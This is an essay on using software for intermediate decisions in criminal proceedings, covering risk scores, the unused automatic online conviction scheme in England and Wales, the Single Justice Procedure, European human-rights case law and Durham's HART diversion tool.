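# Whether AI may take intermediate decisions in criminal proceedings while human judges keep the final sentence

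## The decisions in a criminal case and what it means for software to take them

A criminal case is a series of decisions about one person. A police officer decides whether to make an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge, and a court decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. After a conviction, a court decides the sentence. Software now plays a part in many of these decisions. According to Wroblewski's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), American police departments use it to draft reports, prosecutors use it to manage evidence and support charging decisions, and courts encounter it in risk assessments and in language models that summarise records.

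Some lawyers and officials want software to have a larger role in criminal cases. They propose that it take or support the smaller decisions, such as imposing a fine or referring someone to treatment. A human judge would keep the final sentence, meaning the punishment a court imposes after conviction. Every other decision in the case is an intermediate decision.

Versions of this position differ in how much they hand over to AI, and they conflict over whether it should predict a person's behaviour. Martyn Evans, who chaired the Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission, wants AI to assess the risk of releasing offenders and so help judges choose between jail and community service, according to Industry Slice's *A sharp slice of what matters in Scottish law* (2026). The commission's report, *Justice That Works*, proposes much less. Technology was not central to the commission's remit,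 and the report recommends a government unit to coordinate digital work and ensure that the justice system uses AI ethically. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts of England and Wales, favours AI for summarising files and checking evidence. He warns against tools that forecast what a person will do, as Evans's would, because they carry too much potential for bias, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026).

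Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued a position statement under which AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). It is debatable whether a refusal of bail counts as the "outcome of a case". Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales, argued in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that a machine should make no judicial decision unless the parties have freely agreed to it. He had mostly commercial disputes in mind. In criminal law, Parliament has already gone further than either judge by legislating for automatic conviction and a set fine for a few minor offences.

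### One shoplifter, from arrest to sentence

Leah is a fictional 31-year-old who uses heroin daily, has four convictions for theft and once missed a court date. A security guard stops her outside a supermarket with £90 of meat and razor blades in her bag. The account below simplifies the law of England and Wales.

A police officer arrests Leah, and a custody officer at the station decides whether to hold her. Software could match her face to the shop's camera footage or draft the officer's statement. Neither use of software is a decision about Leah, but both shape the file that everyone later in the case will read.

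The next decision is whether to charge her. In a simple shoplifting case the police can often charge without asking a prosecutor; in more serious cases the Crown Prosecution Service decides. Whoever decides asks whether a court would probably convict her on the evidence and whether a prosecution serves the public interest. Leveson recommends AI that helps prosecutors analyse the evidence and spot missing documents. A system could go further and recommend the charge.

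An alternative to charging Leah is diversion, which means sending a suspect or offender to treatment, rehabilitation or another programme in place of prosecution or custody. If she admits the theft, the police may be able to offer her a conditional caution, under which she would attend drug treatment and face prosecution only if she stopped going. An officer now decides whether to make that offer. Software could make the decision instead, based on its estimate of how likely she is to steal again.

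If the police charge her instead, the custody officer either releases her on bail or holds her for the next court sitting, where magistrates decide whether to grant bail. They mainly consider whether she would miss court or commit more offences, and they can attach conditions to bail, including a drug assessment. A risk score uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend or miss court. This is nearly the same question the magistrates consider, which explains much of the score's appeal at this stage.

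Someone also has to set the hearing date, a task known as listing. The courts plan to try a listing assistant called J-AI, which flags cases that need action and helps judges with scheduling, according to Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*. Listing determines how long a defendant in custody waits for a hearing, even though it looks like office work.

The plea is Leah's own decision, and software could contribute to it only through the advice she gets. An early guilty plea earns a lighter sentence. If she is in custody and expects a short sentence, pleading guilty may also be the quickest way home, so a refusal of bail can push her towards pleading guilty. Conviction follows automatically from a guilty plea. If she denies the theft, magistrates will usually hear the evidence and decide whether she is guilty.

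Before Leah is sentenced, a probation officer may interview her and write a report for the court. *Automating Injustice* (2021) lists two tools that the prison and probation service uses at this stage, the Offender Assessment System and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. Every probation officer in England and Wales now also has a program that records and transcribes conversations with offenders, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. If the program wrongly transcribes Leah's answer about when she last used heroin, and the officer doesn't notice, the error can reach the magistrates. They choose between a discharge, a fine, a community order with drug treatment, and prison. Software could give them a score, a recommended sentence or a draft of their reasons.

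### Why "intermediate" is ambiguous

Fines and referrals to treatment are the standard examples of small decisions that software might take. But each can be either an intermediate decision or part of the final sentence, and the distinction between the two is supposed to protect the judge's role.

A fine can be an administrative penalty, an offer to avoid prosecution, or a sentence. German speeding fines are usually administrative penalties, which an authority issues without involving a criminal court. Scottish prosecutors can offer a "fiscal fine", and a suspect who accepts it does not go to trial. In England and Wales, a fine is the most common sentence that criminal courts pass. Whether fines count as intermediate decisions is therefore open to dispute, and saying that AI could "decide fines" leaves unclear whether AI could pass sentences.

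Treatment is just as hard to classify. For Leah, it could be a condition of a caution, a condition of bail or part of a community order. The clinic and weekly appointments might be identical in all three, but who can order the treatment and what happens if she stops attending would differ. She would be prosecuted for the original theft under a caution, perhaps held in custody until trial if on bail, and returned to court for breach under a community order.

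Even the work of sentencing can be divided. For Scottish community sentences, the Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission holds that the sheriff, the judge who imposes the order, should weigh its aims, such as retribution and rehabilitation. The social worker should choose the precise means, because social workers know the person and deal with her directly. A supporter of automation can ask why software may not help with that choice, but the commission's reason counts against software as much as against the sheriff.

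"Intermediate" can be defined in two ways, and each has an awkward result. If it refers to the kind of measure, so that fines and treatment always count, software would be passing sentences in a large share of criminal cases. If it refers to the stage of the case, so that everything before sentencing counts, software could detain Leah for six weeks before trial but could not fine her £80 afterwards.

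### Sorting the decisions by what they do

Four properties of a decision matter more than its place in the sequence: its effect on liberty, how much discretion it allows, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much it influences the final outcome. The entries below are rough judgements for a case like Leah's.

| Decision | Effect on liberty | Room for discretion | Reversibility | Influence on the final outcome |
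|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | None by itself | Wide | A prosecutor can drop it | Without it there is no sentence |
| Diversion | Slight if offered | Wide | A refusal rarely gets a review | Takes the place of a sentence |
| Release before trial | Severe if refused | Considerable, within legal tests | A court can release her later; the lost days stay lost | Strong, through the plea and through lost work or housing |
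| Hearing date | Sets the length of any detention | Moderate | Easy until the day | Usually slight |
| Conviction on a guilty plea | None by itself | Almost none | Possible, but the record does harm meanwhile | Opens the way to sentence |
| Fine | None unless unpaid | Narrow if the amount is fixed | The state can repay the money | May be the whole sentence |
| Community order or prison | Moderate to severe | Wide | An appeal can shorten it; time served stays served | It is the final outcome |

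A fixed fine for a minor offence ranks as the easiest decision to automate, although a court may impose it as a sentence. Detention before trial ranks close to prison, although it is an intermediate decision. Diversion is harder to place because mistakenly offering it seems to do the defendant little harm, while mistakenly refusing it may lead to her conviction, and she may never learn that she was considered for it.

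Discretion is the property on which the two sides differ most. The mathematics magazine Plus retells a case from a 2021 paper by Tiarks, in which an offender had seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The facts of the offence had not changed, but the judges disagreed about the purpose of the sentence. English law lists five purposes without ranking them, so a program that recommends a sentence has to give some of them more weight than others, even if its makers don't realise it.

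*Could AI play a role in the justice system?* (2022) distinguishes "desirable inconsistency" between judges, which comes from attention to the individual, from the undesirable kind that comes from bias or fatigue. It cites research on Israeli courts which found that favourable rulings fell to nearly zero before lunch. Critics have since objected that the cases were not heard in random order, so hunger may explain less of the drop than the figure suggests. The general point in favour of automation still holds, because human decision-makers do vary for bad reasons and a fair comparison measures software against their actual performance.

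### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision takes legal effect without a human considering the individual case. Decision support is a score, recommendation or draft that goes to a human who then decides. An override is a decision by that human that departs from the software's recommendation.

Vos calls this distinction the problem he finds hardest in this area, because software can produce advice far faster than a judge can check it. He argues that a judge given 1,000 recommendations will approve them under pressure of time and money. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or two full working weeks. Legal Cheek notes that the October position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. That is the right rule if somebody also pays for the judge's time. If judges rarely override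 the software, someone should check whether they are still thinking about its advice, though the software may simply be right most of the time.

Support can also shape a decision well before any recommendation appears. Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, says that judges should not outsource their thinking to an algorithm, but he sees a use for AI in sorting cases and summarising long documents, according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. If a summary omits Leah's three months off heroin last year, the magistrates still reason for themselves, but without knowing something relevant about her.

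The line between supporting a decision and automating it is even less clear when a program filters the cases that people see. Suppose police officers personally decide each offer of diversion, but see only suspects whom a program has scored as suitable. The program supports the officers' decisions about the suspects it lists, but automatically refuses diversion to those it leaves out. Legislators have had to decide how much human attention a decision needs before it stops being automated, and they have not all reached the same answer.

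A second distinction is between rule-based and machine-learning systems. A rule-based system applies fixed rules written by people, such as a set fine for a defendant who pleads guilty to fare evasion. A lawyer can read the rule and argue that it is wrong or does not fit the client. A machine-learning system derives its rules from past data. To produce a reoffending score, developers model how recorded facts relate to outcomes in past cases, test the model on new cases to improve it, and then apply it to a defendant, who receives a score on a scale of ten (Franssen, 2023).

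The patterns such a system learns can be hard to explain. In the 2022 article, New Zealand researchers trained a model on 302 assault cases and their sentences. It linked the word "firearm" with longer sentences, which makes sense, and the word "Facebook" with shorter ones, which nobody could explain. Its predictions were off by 12 months on average. The researchers proposed it as a way for judges to study their own habits, not as a way to pass sentence.

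Many tools in use fall between the two types. Statisticians derive a formula from old cases, and the software applies it unchanged for years. OxRec, a risk score that the Dutch probation service has used since 2018, works this way. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it as a test case for where classical statistics ends and AI begins under European law. Whether anyone can show a defendant the formula matters more to her than whether the tool is classified as AI.

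### Reading a risk score

Suppose a tool scores ten released defendants from 1 to 10, one person at each score. Over the next year, only the people with scores of 10, 8 and 5 reoffend. The court treats a score of 7 or more as high risk.

Four people are then labelled high risk. Two of them, who scored 9 and 7, do not reoffend. They are false positives, because the tool predicted that they would. The person who scored 5 is labelled low risk but reoffends, so she is a false negative.

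The usual measure of such a tool is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the three reoffenders with each of the seven others makes 21 pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in 17 of them (seven for the person at 10, six for the one at 8, four for the one at 5), so the AUC is 17/21, or about 0.81. Published risk tools often have a lower AUC, and even with this one, half the people labeled high risk do not reoffend.

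Moving the cut-off changes who suffers the errors. If the court detains everyone who scores 10 or above, there are no false positives and two false negatives. If it detains everyone who scores 5 or above, there are three false positives and no false negatives. The AUC is 0.81 in both cases. Choosing a cut-off means deciding whether it is worse to lock up someone harmless or to release someone who steals again, and data cannot settle that. False positives are also less visible than false negatives. If the court detains the person who scored 9, nobody will find out that she would have stayed out of trouble.

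The AUC also measures only ranking, so a tool can score well on it by putting people in a sensible order and still give every one of them a probability that is far too low.

### Reliability, accountability and due process

The Dutch justice inspectorate found in February 2026 that OxRec, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, had swapped the formulas for prisoners and suspects and used wrong figures in its calculations, according to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026). About a quarter of the assessments may have been wrong. The tool mostly put the risk too low, especially for drug users and people with serious mental illness. The probation service used it about 44,000 times a year and announced after the report that it would stop for the time being.

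To be reliable, decisions must be right often enough for the people they concern, and like cases must come out alike. Judges should check whether a tool suits the case in hand as well as whether it is accurate, according to a University of Surrey review reported in Science Codex's *AI sentencing tools need to be closely scrutinised, says new study*. OxRec's suitability would have been a problem even if its formulas had not been swapped. Its makers had tuned important settings to data that were 16 to 24 years old and came from Swedish prisoners, according to ANP's *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, and the Dutch probation service applied them to suspects as well as prisoners.

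Accountability requires a person or body that must explain the decision, correct it and take the consequences. The Dutch arrangement formally met this requirement, since probation staff were free to disregard the score and judges were free to disregard the staff. But ANP reports that staff were told in an internal podcast that their own judgement without OxRec was about as reliable as tossing a coin. An official who overrides the score after hearing that takes a personal risk that one who follows it does not. The inspectors did not examine how often staff or judges had adopted wrong scores, so it is unknown how many decisions went wrong as a result.

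Due process requires that the person affected know the case against her, have a chance to answer it before somebody impartial, receive reasons and be able to appeal. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos doubts that an AI could ever be one, though he grants that others disagree. For a risk score, due process means that Leah should know that the score exists and which facts went into it. OxRec used income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. A defendant can correct either entry if it is wrong, but if it is right she can do little except argue that it should not count.

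Appeals would not have caught OxRec's main fault anyway, because a defendant whose risk the tool has understated has no reason to complain. An inspector or auditor has to find that sort of error.

These protections are also weakest at some of the stages where software looks most harmless. Leah gets a hearing on bail and on sentence, can have a lawyer speak for her, and can challenge the result. If a score had ruled her out of diversion at the police station, she would have had no hearing and quite possibly would not have known that the score existed.

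## Automatic convictions and fines in England and Wales

Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* added sections 16G to 16M to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980. These sections allow a defendant charged with a minor crime to plead guilty online and receive a conviction and a fixed fine without a magistrate or anyone else considering the case. The fine is the whole punishment, so the procedure automates the final sentence as well as the steps before it.

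The sections came into force on 7 November 2023, but by May 2026 the government had not named any offence to which they apply, so nobody could use the procedure. The evidence about it therefore comes from its design and from the record of the Single Justice Procedure, an older system in which one magistrate decides minor cases from the documents alone.

### From the charge to the fine

The procedure covers only summary offences, which magistrates try without a jury, and only those that cannot lead to prison. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, must list each eligible offence in regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Leah's shoplifting could never qualify because a court can imprison someone for theft, but speeding could. Parliament evidently had motoring offences in mind, since the Act allows for penalty points on a driving record.

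The procedure is open to adults and companies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Ministry of Justice had said that it would apply only to people who were over 18 when they committed the offence. The Act requires only that they were at least 18 when charged, so it would also cover someone who committed an offence at 17 and was charged after turning 18.

The government once published a list of offences and fines in *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), draft regulations that it later withdrew. The figures make it possible to work through an example case.

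Owen, who like Leah is fictional, is 23 and works in a warehouse. The only ticket machine at his station is broken, so he boards the train without a ticket, and an inspector takes his name at his destination. The fare was £7.40. The train company decides to prosecute him for failing to produce a valid ticket.

Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020*, the company has to send Owen a written charge, its evidence or a summary of it, and notices explaining his choices. He has 15 business days to respond. He can plead not guilty, plead guilty at a hearing, plead guilty and let a single magistrate sentence him on the papers, or accept automatic conviction.

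Owen accepts automatic conviction on his phone one Thursday evening, which means he pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and the penalty. He has five business days to change his mind. He does nothing, so at the end of the following Thursday he is convicted without anyone independent of the train company having read its evidence.

The draft regulations set the fine for this offence at £66 and added a 40% surcharge of £26.40. They also allowed up to £10 in compensation, which would cover Owen's £7.40 fare. The total is £99.80 before prosecution costs. If the company claims £60 in costs, he owes £159.80 and has 28 days to pay. The fine would have been £80 for the same lapse on a Manchester tram and £123 for fishing without a licence.

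The prosecutor sets both the compensation and the costs. The Act caps the compensation but not the costs, although the ministry promised a "standardised amount", according to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*. In Owen's case the prosecutor is also the company that lost the fare. The procedure automates the role of the magistrate, who was the only neutral person in the case. People with an interest in the result still decide whether to prosecute Owen and how much to claim from him.

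Owen is innocent, because the national railway byelaws exempt passengers who start their journey at a station with no working ticket facilities. He pleaded guilty because he knew the inspector was right that he had no ticket.

Owen can still ask a magistrates' court to set the conviction aside under section 16M, and the court may do so if the conviction appears "unjust" to it. A single magistrate can grant the request, but only a fuller bench can refuse it, after both sides have had the chance to attend and argue. If Owen succeeds, the charge remains, so the company can continue the prosecution and he can plead not guilty. The court can also replace a penalty with its own sentence if the amount is unjust. New procedural rules took effect in October 2025, and *The Criminal Procedure Rules*, by the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, still provide for these applications.

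Schedule 2 to the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* bars Owen from appealing to the Crown Court, except against a sentence that magistrates have put in place of the automatic penalty. People who plead guilty before magistrates in the ordinary way cannot normally appeal against conviction either, but they can appeal against their sentence, a right Owen loses if the automatic penalty stands.

### Why nobody has used it

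The government laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 4 December 2023. They covered travelling without a valid ticket on a train, tram or metro, and rod fishing without a licence. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) describes these offences as straightforward and common, and says courts had sentenced enough of them to give a reliable guide to the standard fine.

Seven weeks later, on 23 January 2024, the government withdrew the draft from both Houses. UK Parliament's record of the regulations (2023) lists the withdrawal without a reason. The joint committee that checks such drafts for legal defects had raised no concern in December, so a drafting error is unlikely to be the reason.

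No replacement had followed by 21 May 2026, when the barrister Alex McHugh's practice note for lawyers, *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, was last updated. An automatic conviction is lawful only for an offence on the list, so without a list there can have been no lawful automatic convictions. The power is still in the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, and a minister could revive the scheme with short regulations approved by a vote in each House.

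The withdrawal also means there are no results to study. The ministry had planned to publish how many defendants received the offer, how many accepted, and how many changed their minds during the five days. Those figures would not have included how many of the people who accepted had a defence.

### One magistrate and no hearing

Without the automatic option, Owen's case would probably go through the Single Justice Procedure. It began in April 2015 and covers the same class of offence, namely summary offences that are not punishable with prison and are committed by an adult or an organisation. One magistrate, with a legal adviser to consult, reads the papers in private and decides both guilt and sentence. The procedure is one of the most common routes to a criminal conviction in England and Wales. It handles about three-quarters of a million cases a year, many of them about television licences,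 car tax, car insurance or speeding.

The two procedures differ most in how they treat a defendant who does not reply. In the Single Justice Procedure the magistrate can try the case anyway, using only the prosecutor's documents. Notices usually come by post, and the defence firm Olliers writes in *Fare evasion convictions quashed* that many people are convicted without ever having received one. The firm gives no number and makes money from such clients, but the law recognises the risk and lets a person who did not know about the case formally declare this and have the case reopened.

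Automatic conviction requires the defendant to respond, so the software could not convict somebody who had moved house and never saw the letter. On this point it would be safer than the magistrate. But under section 16G, an acceptance that appears to come from Owen counts as Owen's, so a flatmate or former partner who had his letter could plead guilty in his name. Owen would then have to persuade a court that the conviction was unjust.

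The best-known failures of the Single Justice Procedure concern people who were too ill to deal with the notice sent to them. Tristan Kirk, courts correspondent of the London *Standard*, has spent years reading the files and has reported convictions of people with dementia or serious mental illness, often for letting their car insurance or tax lapse. In some of these cases a relative had written to the court to explain. The relative's letter went to the magistrate, but the prosecutor, who could have dropped the case as not worth pursuing, generally did not see it. In 2024 the Magistrates' Association asked for prosecutors to read every such letter before a magistrate decides the case.

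These cases count against both procedures. They show that a human decision-maker can have the explanation available and still convict. They also show that a human would have been most useful before the case reached the magistrate, and automatic conviction would not add anyone at that stage. A daughter who handled her mother's post might well accept a conviction online to be rid of the matter, without writing a letter to explain the circumstances.

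In 2024 it emerged that train companies had used the Single Justice Procedure to prosecute passengers under an 1889 railway statute, although the procedure did not cover that offence. On 15 August 2024 the Chief Magistrate quashed six convictions as test cases, and just over 59,000 more were overturned in the following months, according to the *Annex B timeline* from the rail regulator, ORR. Northern brought 28,631 of these prosecutions between August 2020 and May 2024, the most of any company in the press reports. The court declared them all void in a two-minute hearing, according to The Railway Magazine's *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped*.

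For almost four years, magistrates and their legal advisers handled these cases and nobody stopped the cases, although they only needed to check whether the offence was on a list. Software is good at that kind of check. A program that compared the charge with the permitted offences would have rejected Northern's first case in August 2020, but if its programmers had entered the list wrongly, it would have passed all 28,631. A magistrate's involvement showed little about how carefully anyone was checking.

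Reform has been slow. In November 2024, after press stories about passengers who had made honest mistakes with their tickets, the government commissioned a review of how train companies protect their revenue. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on the oversight of private prosecutors, including their use of the Single Justice Procedure. *Industrial scale prosecution* (2025), a report by the penal reform charity Transform Justice, drew on the rail review. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules, discussed the charity's case for radical reform and remarked that other procedures had comparable faults. It agreed to look at the rules again once Parliament changed the underlying law, according to its *3 October 2025 minutes* (2025).

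Appeals from magistrates' courts may change sooner. The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which reached the House of Lords in October 2026, is part of a plan to replace the automatic right of appeal with a permission stage, as the Ministry of Justice's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive* (2026) explains. A defendant would then have to persuade a judge that an appeal deserved a hearing. Because defendants convicted in the ordinary way would lose their automatic right of appeal, the gap between ordinary and automatic convictions would narrow.

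### Whether a click is informed consent

The government's main argument was that nobody would have to use the automatic procedure. When it consulted on it in 2016, most respondents agreed with the idea and 20% did not. Objectors disliked the absence of a judge and thought defendants should be heard in court. Some feared "sentencing by algorithm", according to IBTimes UK. The ministry replied that the procedure would be open only to defendants who pleaded guilty, offered no mitigating circumstances and chose the automatic route, and that anybody who wanted to explain their circumstances could go to a magistrate instead.

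The ministry also reasonably pointed out that a defendant who turns down automatic conviction for a missing train ticket usually has his case decided on paper, by a magistrate working through a pile of similar cases, rather than at a hearing. If he plainly did it and has nothing to add, it is hard to say what he gains from that. A fixed fine at least cannot vary with the defendant's name or the magistrate's mood.

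The other attraction was speed, which would free magistrates to spend more time on serious cases. But with only the initial offences included, the ministry expected the change to cost £168,000 in lost income, with savings to come "as more offences get added". It promised a review within two years "with a view to expanding" the list. The financial case therefore depended on adding offences, and it would be a mistake to judge the scheme as if it would only ever cover fare evasion and fishing offences.

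Kent Law Society objected to the choice of fare evasion because a fixed penalty treats a passenger who could not afford a ticket the same as one who could but chose not to buy it. The ministry answered that the procedure would cover only offences such as failing to show a ticket, where dishonesty does not matter. This answers the objection about guilt but not about the fine, because English courts normally scale fines to income. If £66 is close to the average fine that magistrates impose, a cleaner on a low wage would pay more under the automatic procedure than before a magistrate, and a solicitor would pay less. The cleaner could choose to have a magistrate decide her case after receiving a statement of her finances, but she would need to know that this would lower her fine.

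JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and Fair Trials, which campaigns for defendants' rights, briefed Parliament against the whole scheme. They too feared that people would plead guilty without understanding the charge or realising that they had a defence. Pleading guilty to deal quickly with a frightening letter is most tempting to people who are ill, struggle to read official English or are already in debt, and they are also less likely to get advice.

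An adult's conviction that leads to a fine also stays "unspent" for a year, during which Owen would have to disclose it to any employer who asked. Visa forms may ask about it even after that. A train company can charge a penalty fare without prosecuting anyone, which would have left Owen with no conviction.

Neither side thinks that software should decide a disputed case, and the government accepted that a case with real mitigation belongs before a magistrate. They disagree about who should decide which cases go to a magistrate. The ministry left that choice to defendants, but a defendant who does not know that a broken machine is a defence will wrongly choose automatic conviction.

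The mistake has a fair chance of being noticed in a courtroom. If Owen told the court that he was guilty but the machine had been broken, the legal adviser should intervene, because a court must not accept a guilty plea that comes with a defence. A single magistrate might notice the same statement in his letter. The 2022 Act makes no provision for an acceptance that comes with a defence.

The ministry planned instructions on every screen, telephone support and help for people who have trouble with computers. This would help people complete the form, but Owen would benefit more if he had to state, before he could accept, whether his station had a working ticket machine, and if answering no ended the automatic route. For offences with only a few possible defences, a few such questions would answer much of the objection about missed defences, and a website is a more reliable way to ask them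 than a leaflet. The questions would be far less useful to someone who panics and clicks through everything.

*Northern Trains Ltd v Ballington*, a City, University of London blog post on the test cases, suggests that the problem is real. It describes passengers at unstaffed stations with broken ticket machines who cannot tell whether they may board. It also gives the train companies' argument that fare evasion costs them £240 million a year and that honest passengers make up the loss.

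### Öztürk v Germany and the right to a court

Decades earlier, Germany had faced the question of whether small penalties could be imposed without a judge. In 1978 Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish citizen living there, drove into a parked car, and the local authority fined him 60 marks for careless driving. He objected, so a court heard the case with an interpreter. He then withdrew his objection, and the court billed him for the interpreter's fee, which was slightly more than the fine.

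The European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a free interpreter. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), Germany had billed Mr Öztürk for an interpreter after he was accused of a minor traffic offence. It argued that he had not faced a criminal charge, because it had taken such offences out of its criminal law and made them administrative. The European Court of Human Rights held that the offence was still criminal under the Convention, because the traffic rule applied to every road user and the fine was meant to punish and deter. Germany should therefore not have billed him.

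The court did accept the system of fines itself. A state may let a body that is not a court prosecute and punish minor offences, as long as the person can challenge the decision before a tribunal that offers all the guarantees of a fair trial. Later judgments added that this tribunal must be able to overturn the decision on the facts as well as on the law.

On this reasoning, the software does not have to be an independent and impartial tribunal, as long as one can review the conviction afterwards. A magistrates' court is such a tribunal, and section 16M lets it cancel the conviction, after which Owen can have a full trial. Convicting a man who has a complete defence seems clearly "unjust".

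The English review is weaker than the German one in two ways. A German driver who objects in time gets a court hearing. Owen has to convince magistrates that his conviction is unjust before he gets a trial, and even then the Act provides only that they "may" set it aside. If they refuse, he cannot go to the Crown Court. He could ask the High Court for judicial review, but it would mainly examine whether the magistrates had acted lawfully and would not rehear the case.

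The government can also answer that Owen could have had a court hearing from the start and turned it down. The Convention allows people to give up a trial. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v Georgia* (2014), a case about plea bargaining, the court accepted this where the defendant had agreed voluntarily, knew the facts and the legal consequences, and had a judge review the agreement. Owen did not know the consequences, and no judge reviews an automatic conviction unless somebody asks. But he faced a bill of about £160, whereas the Georgian case involved a possible prison sentence, and the court has tended to be less strict about minor penalties.

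Mike Freer, the junior minister responsible for the draft regulations, certified that they were compatible with the Convention, and for most defendants he was probably right. The English limits on appeal do not in themselves breach the Convention, because the general right to a criminal appeal comes from a protocol that the United Kingdom has not ratified. Compatibility would be most doubtful if magistrates read "unjust" narrowly and refused to reopen the conviction of someone who had a defence or had not understood what was on the screen. There have been no convictions, so this has not been tested.

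### Data-protection law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the United Kingdom's data-protection rules on decisions that computers take alone. For bodies that enforce the criminal law, the rules now apply when a decision has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious one, and was taken without "meaningful human involvement". The body must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Previously, it could take such a decision only if the law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

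These rules probably cover automatic convictions, but no court has ruled on the question. A conviction certainly has an adverse legal effect, and no official takes part in it. The government could reply that the computer makes no decision, because under section 16H the accused is convicted "by virtue of accepting" the offer. On that view Owen made the decision himself, so a human was meaningfully involved. That reply is not very convincing, since the rules exist to give the person affected access to somebody else who can look at the case.

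Even so, they would add little, because Owen would already get a notice of his conviction and could already apply to magistrates. Data-protection law might entitle him to have a person look at his case without first showing any injustice, which is more than section 16M offers. But only a court can cancel a conviction, so even if an official agreed with him, he would still have to apply to magistrates.

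### A fixed fine and a judgement about a person

Sir Robert Buckland, who was Lord Chancellor when the government introduced the 2022 legislation, has since suggested automating routine sentences more widely. The automatic procedure is weak evidence for doing so, because it is a rule-based system of the simplest kind. Its only inputs are the offence the company has charged and whether the defendant has accepted, and the fine comes from a table. It does not predict behaviour or weigh competing considerations. An engineer could test every possible combination of inputs in an afternoon, which nobody could do for a system that decided whether Leah should have drug treatment.

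The law made automatic convictions and fines possible by removing nearly everything that makes sentencing difficult. It excluded offences that carry prison, defendants who dispute the facts and those who want a court to hear about their circumstances. It also dropped the link between fine and income. Software could restore that link without exercising any discretion, because the government could publish a formula and defendants could check the result. Deciding whether a passenger's excuse is true is a different kind of task. If the train company's records show that the ticket machine at Owen's station was working that morning, and Owen says it was not, somebody has to decide whom to believe. Under the 2022 Act, magistrates still make that decision.

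## Software that chose who was offered rehabilitation in Durham

From 2016, police in County Durham, in north-east England, used software to help decide which arrested people could enter a rehabilitation programme, called Checkpoint, instead of being prosecuted. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted suspects into three bands by their predicted risk of reoffending, and only those in the middle band could join. Eligibility therefore depended on a prediction of what someone would do, unlike a fixed fine, which depends on what they have already done.

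### How HART made a forecast

Geoffrey Barnes, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built HART with the Durham force. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives the fullest account of it. Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice and Barnes supervised her thesis, so she was not neutral, but she reports the tool's failures in detail.

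HART was a random forest, a machine-learning system that combines many decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of questions, such as whether a suspect is under 25 or has an arrest in the past year. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the cases used to build it, so the developers built 509 trees, each from a different random sample of records and a random selection of the facts in them. Each tree voted for one risk band, and the band with the most votes became the forecast.

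The records covered about 104,000 times that Durham police held someone in custody between 2008 and 2012. HART used 34 facts about each suspect. According to the trade site UKAuthority, 29 of them concerned previous offending, and the others included age, gender and the first four characters of the postcode, but not ethnic background. HART also used the number of intelligence reports police held on a suspect, whether or not they were true.

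A high-risk forecast meant that the suspect was expected to commit a serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. Moderate risk meant a less serious offence, and low risk meant no offence. Some votes were close. In one case that Urwin examined, 198 trees voted low and 196 voted moderate, so the suspect would have missed Checkpoint by two votes.

The force also had to decide which mistakes were worse. It most wanted to avoid forecasting low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence, so the developers weighted the model to overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it. They accepted more false positives in return for fewer false negatives.

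### How accurate it was

When the developers tested each tree on records that had not been used to build it, HART put 68.5% of cases in the right band. Urwin then ran HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to build it, and compared its forecasts with what happened over the following two years. Accuracy fell to 62.8%. Putting everybody in the moderate band would have been right in 48% of cases.

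| Forecast | No new offence | Less serious offence | Serious offence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.2% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 18.5% |
| Moderate | 13.6% | 32.5% | 4.9% | 51.0% |
| Low | 24.0% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 30.6% |

The table gives rounded shares of all the 2013 events. Only a third of the high-risk forecasts were right. HART forecast high risk for just 53% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 73% in the developers' own test. Urwin suggests that offending had changed, since recorded violence and sexual offences rose after 2012. Urwin also suggests that the force might need to rebuild the model regularly.

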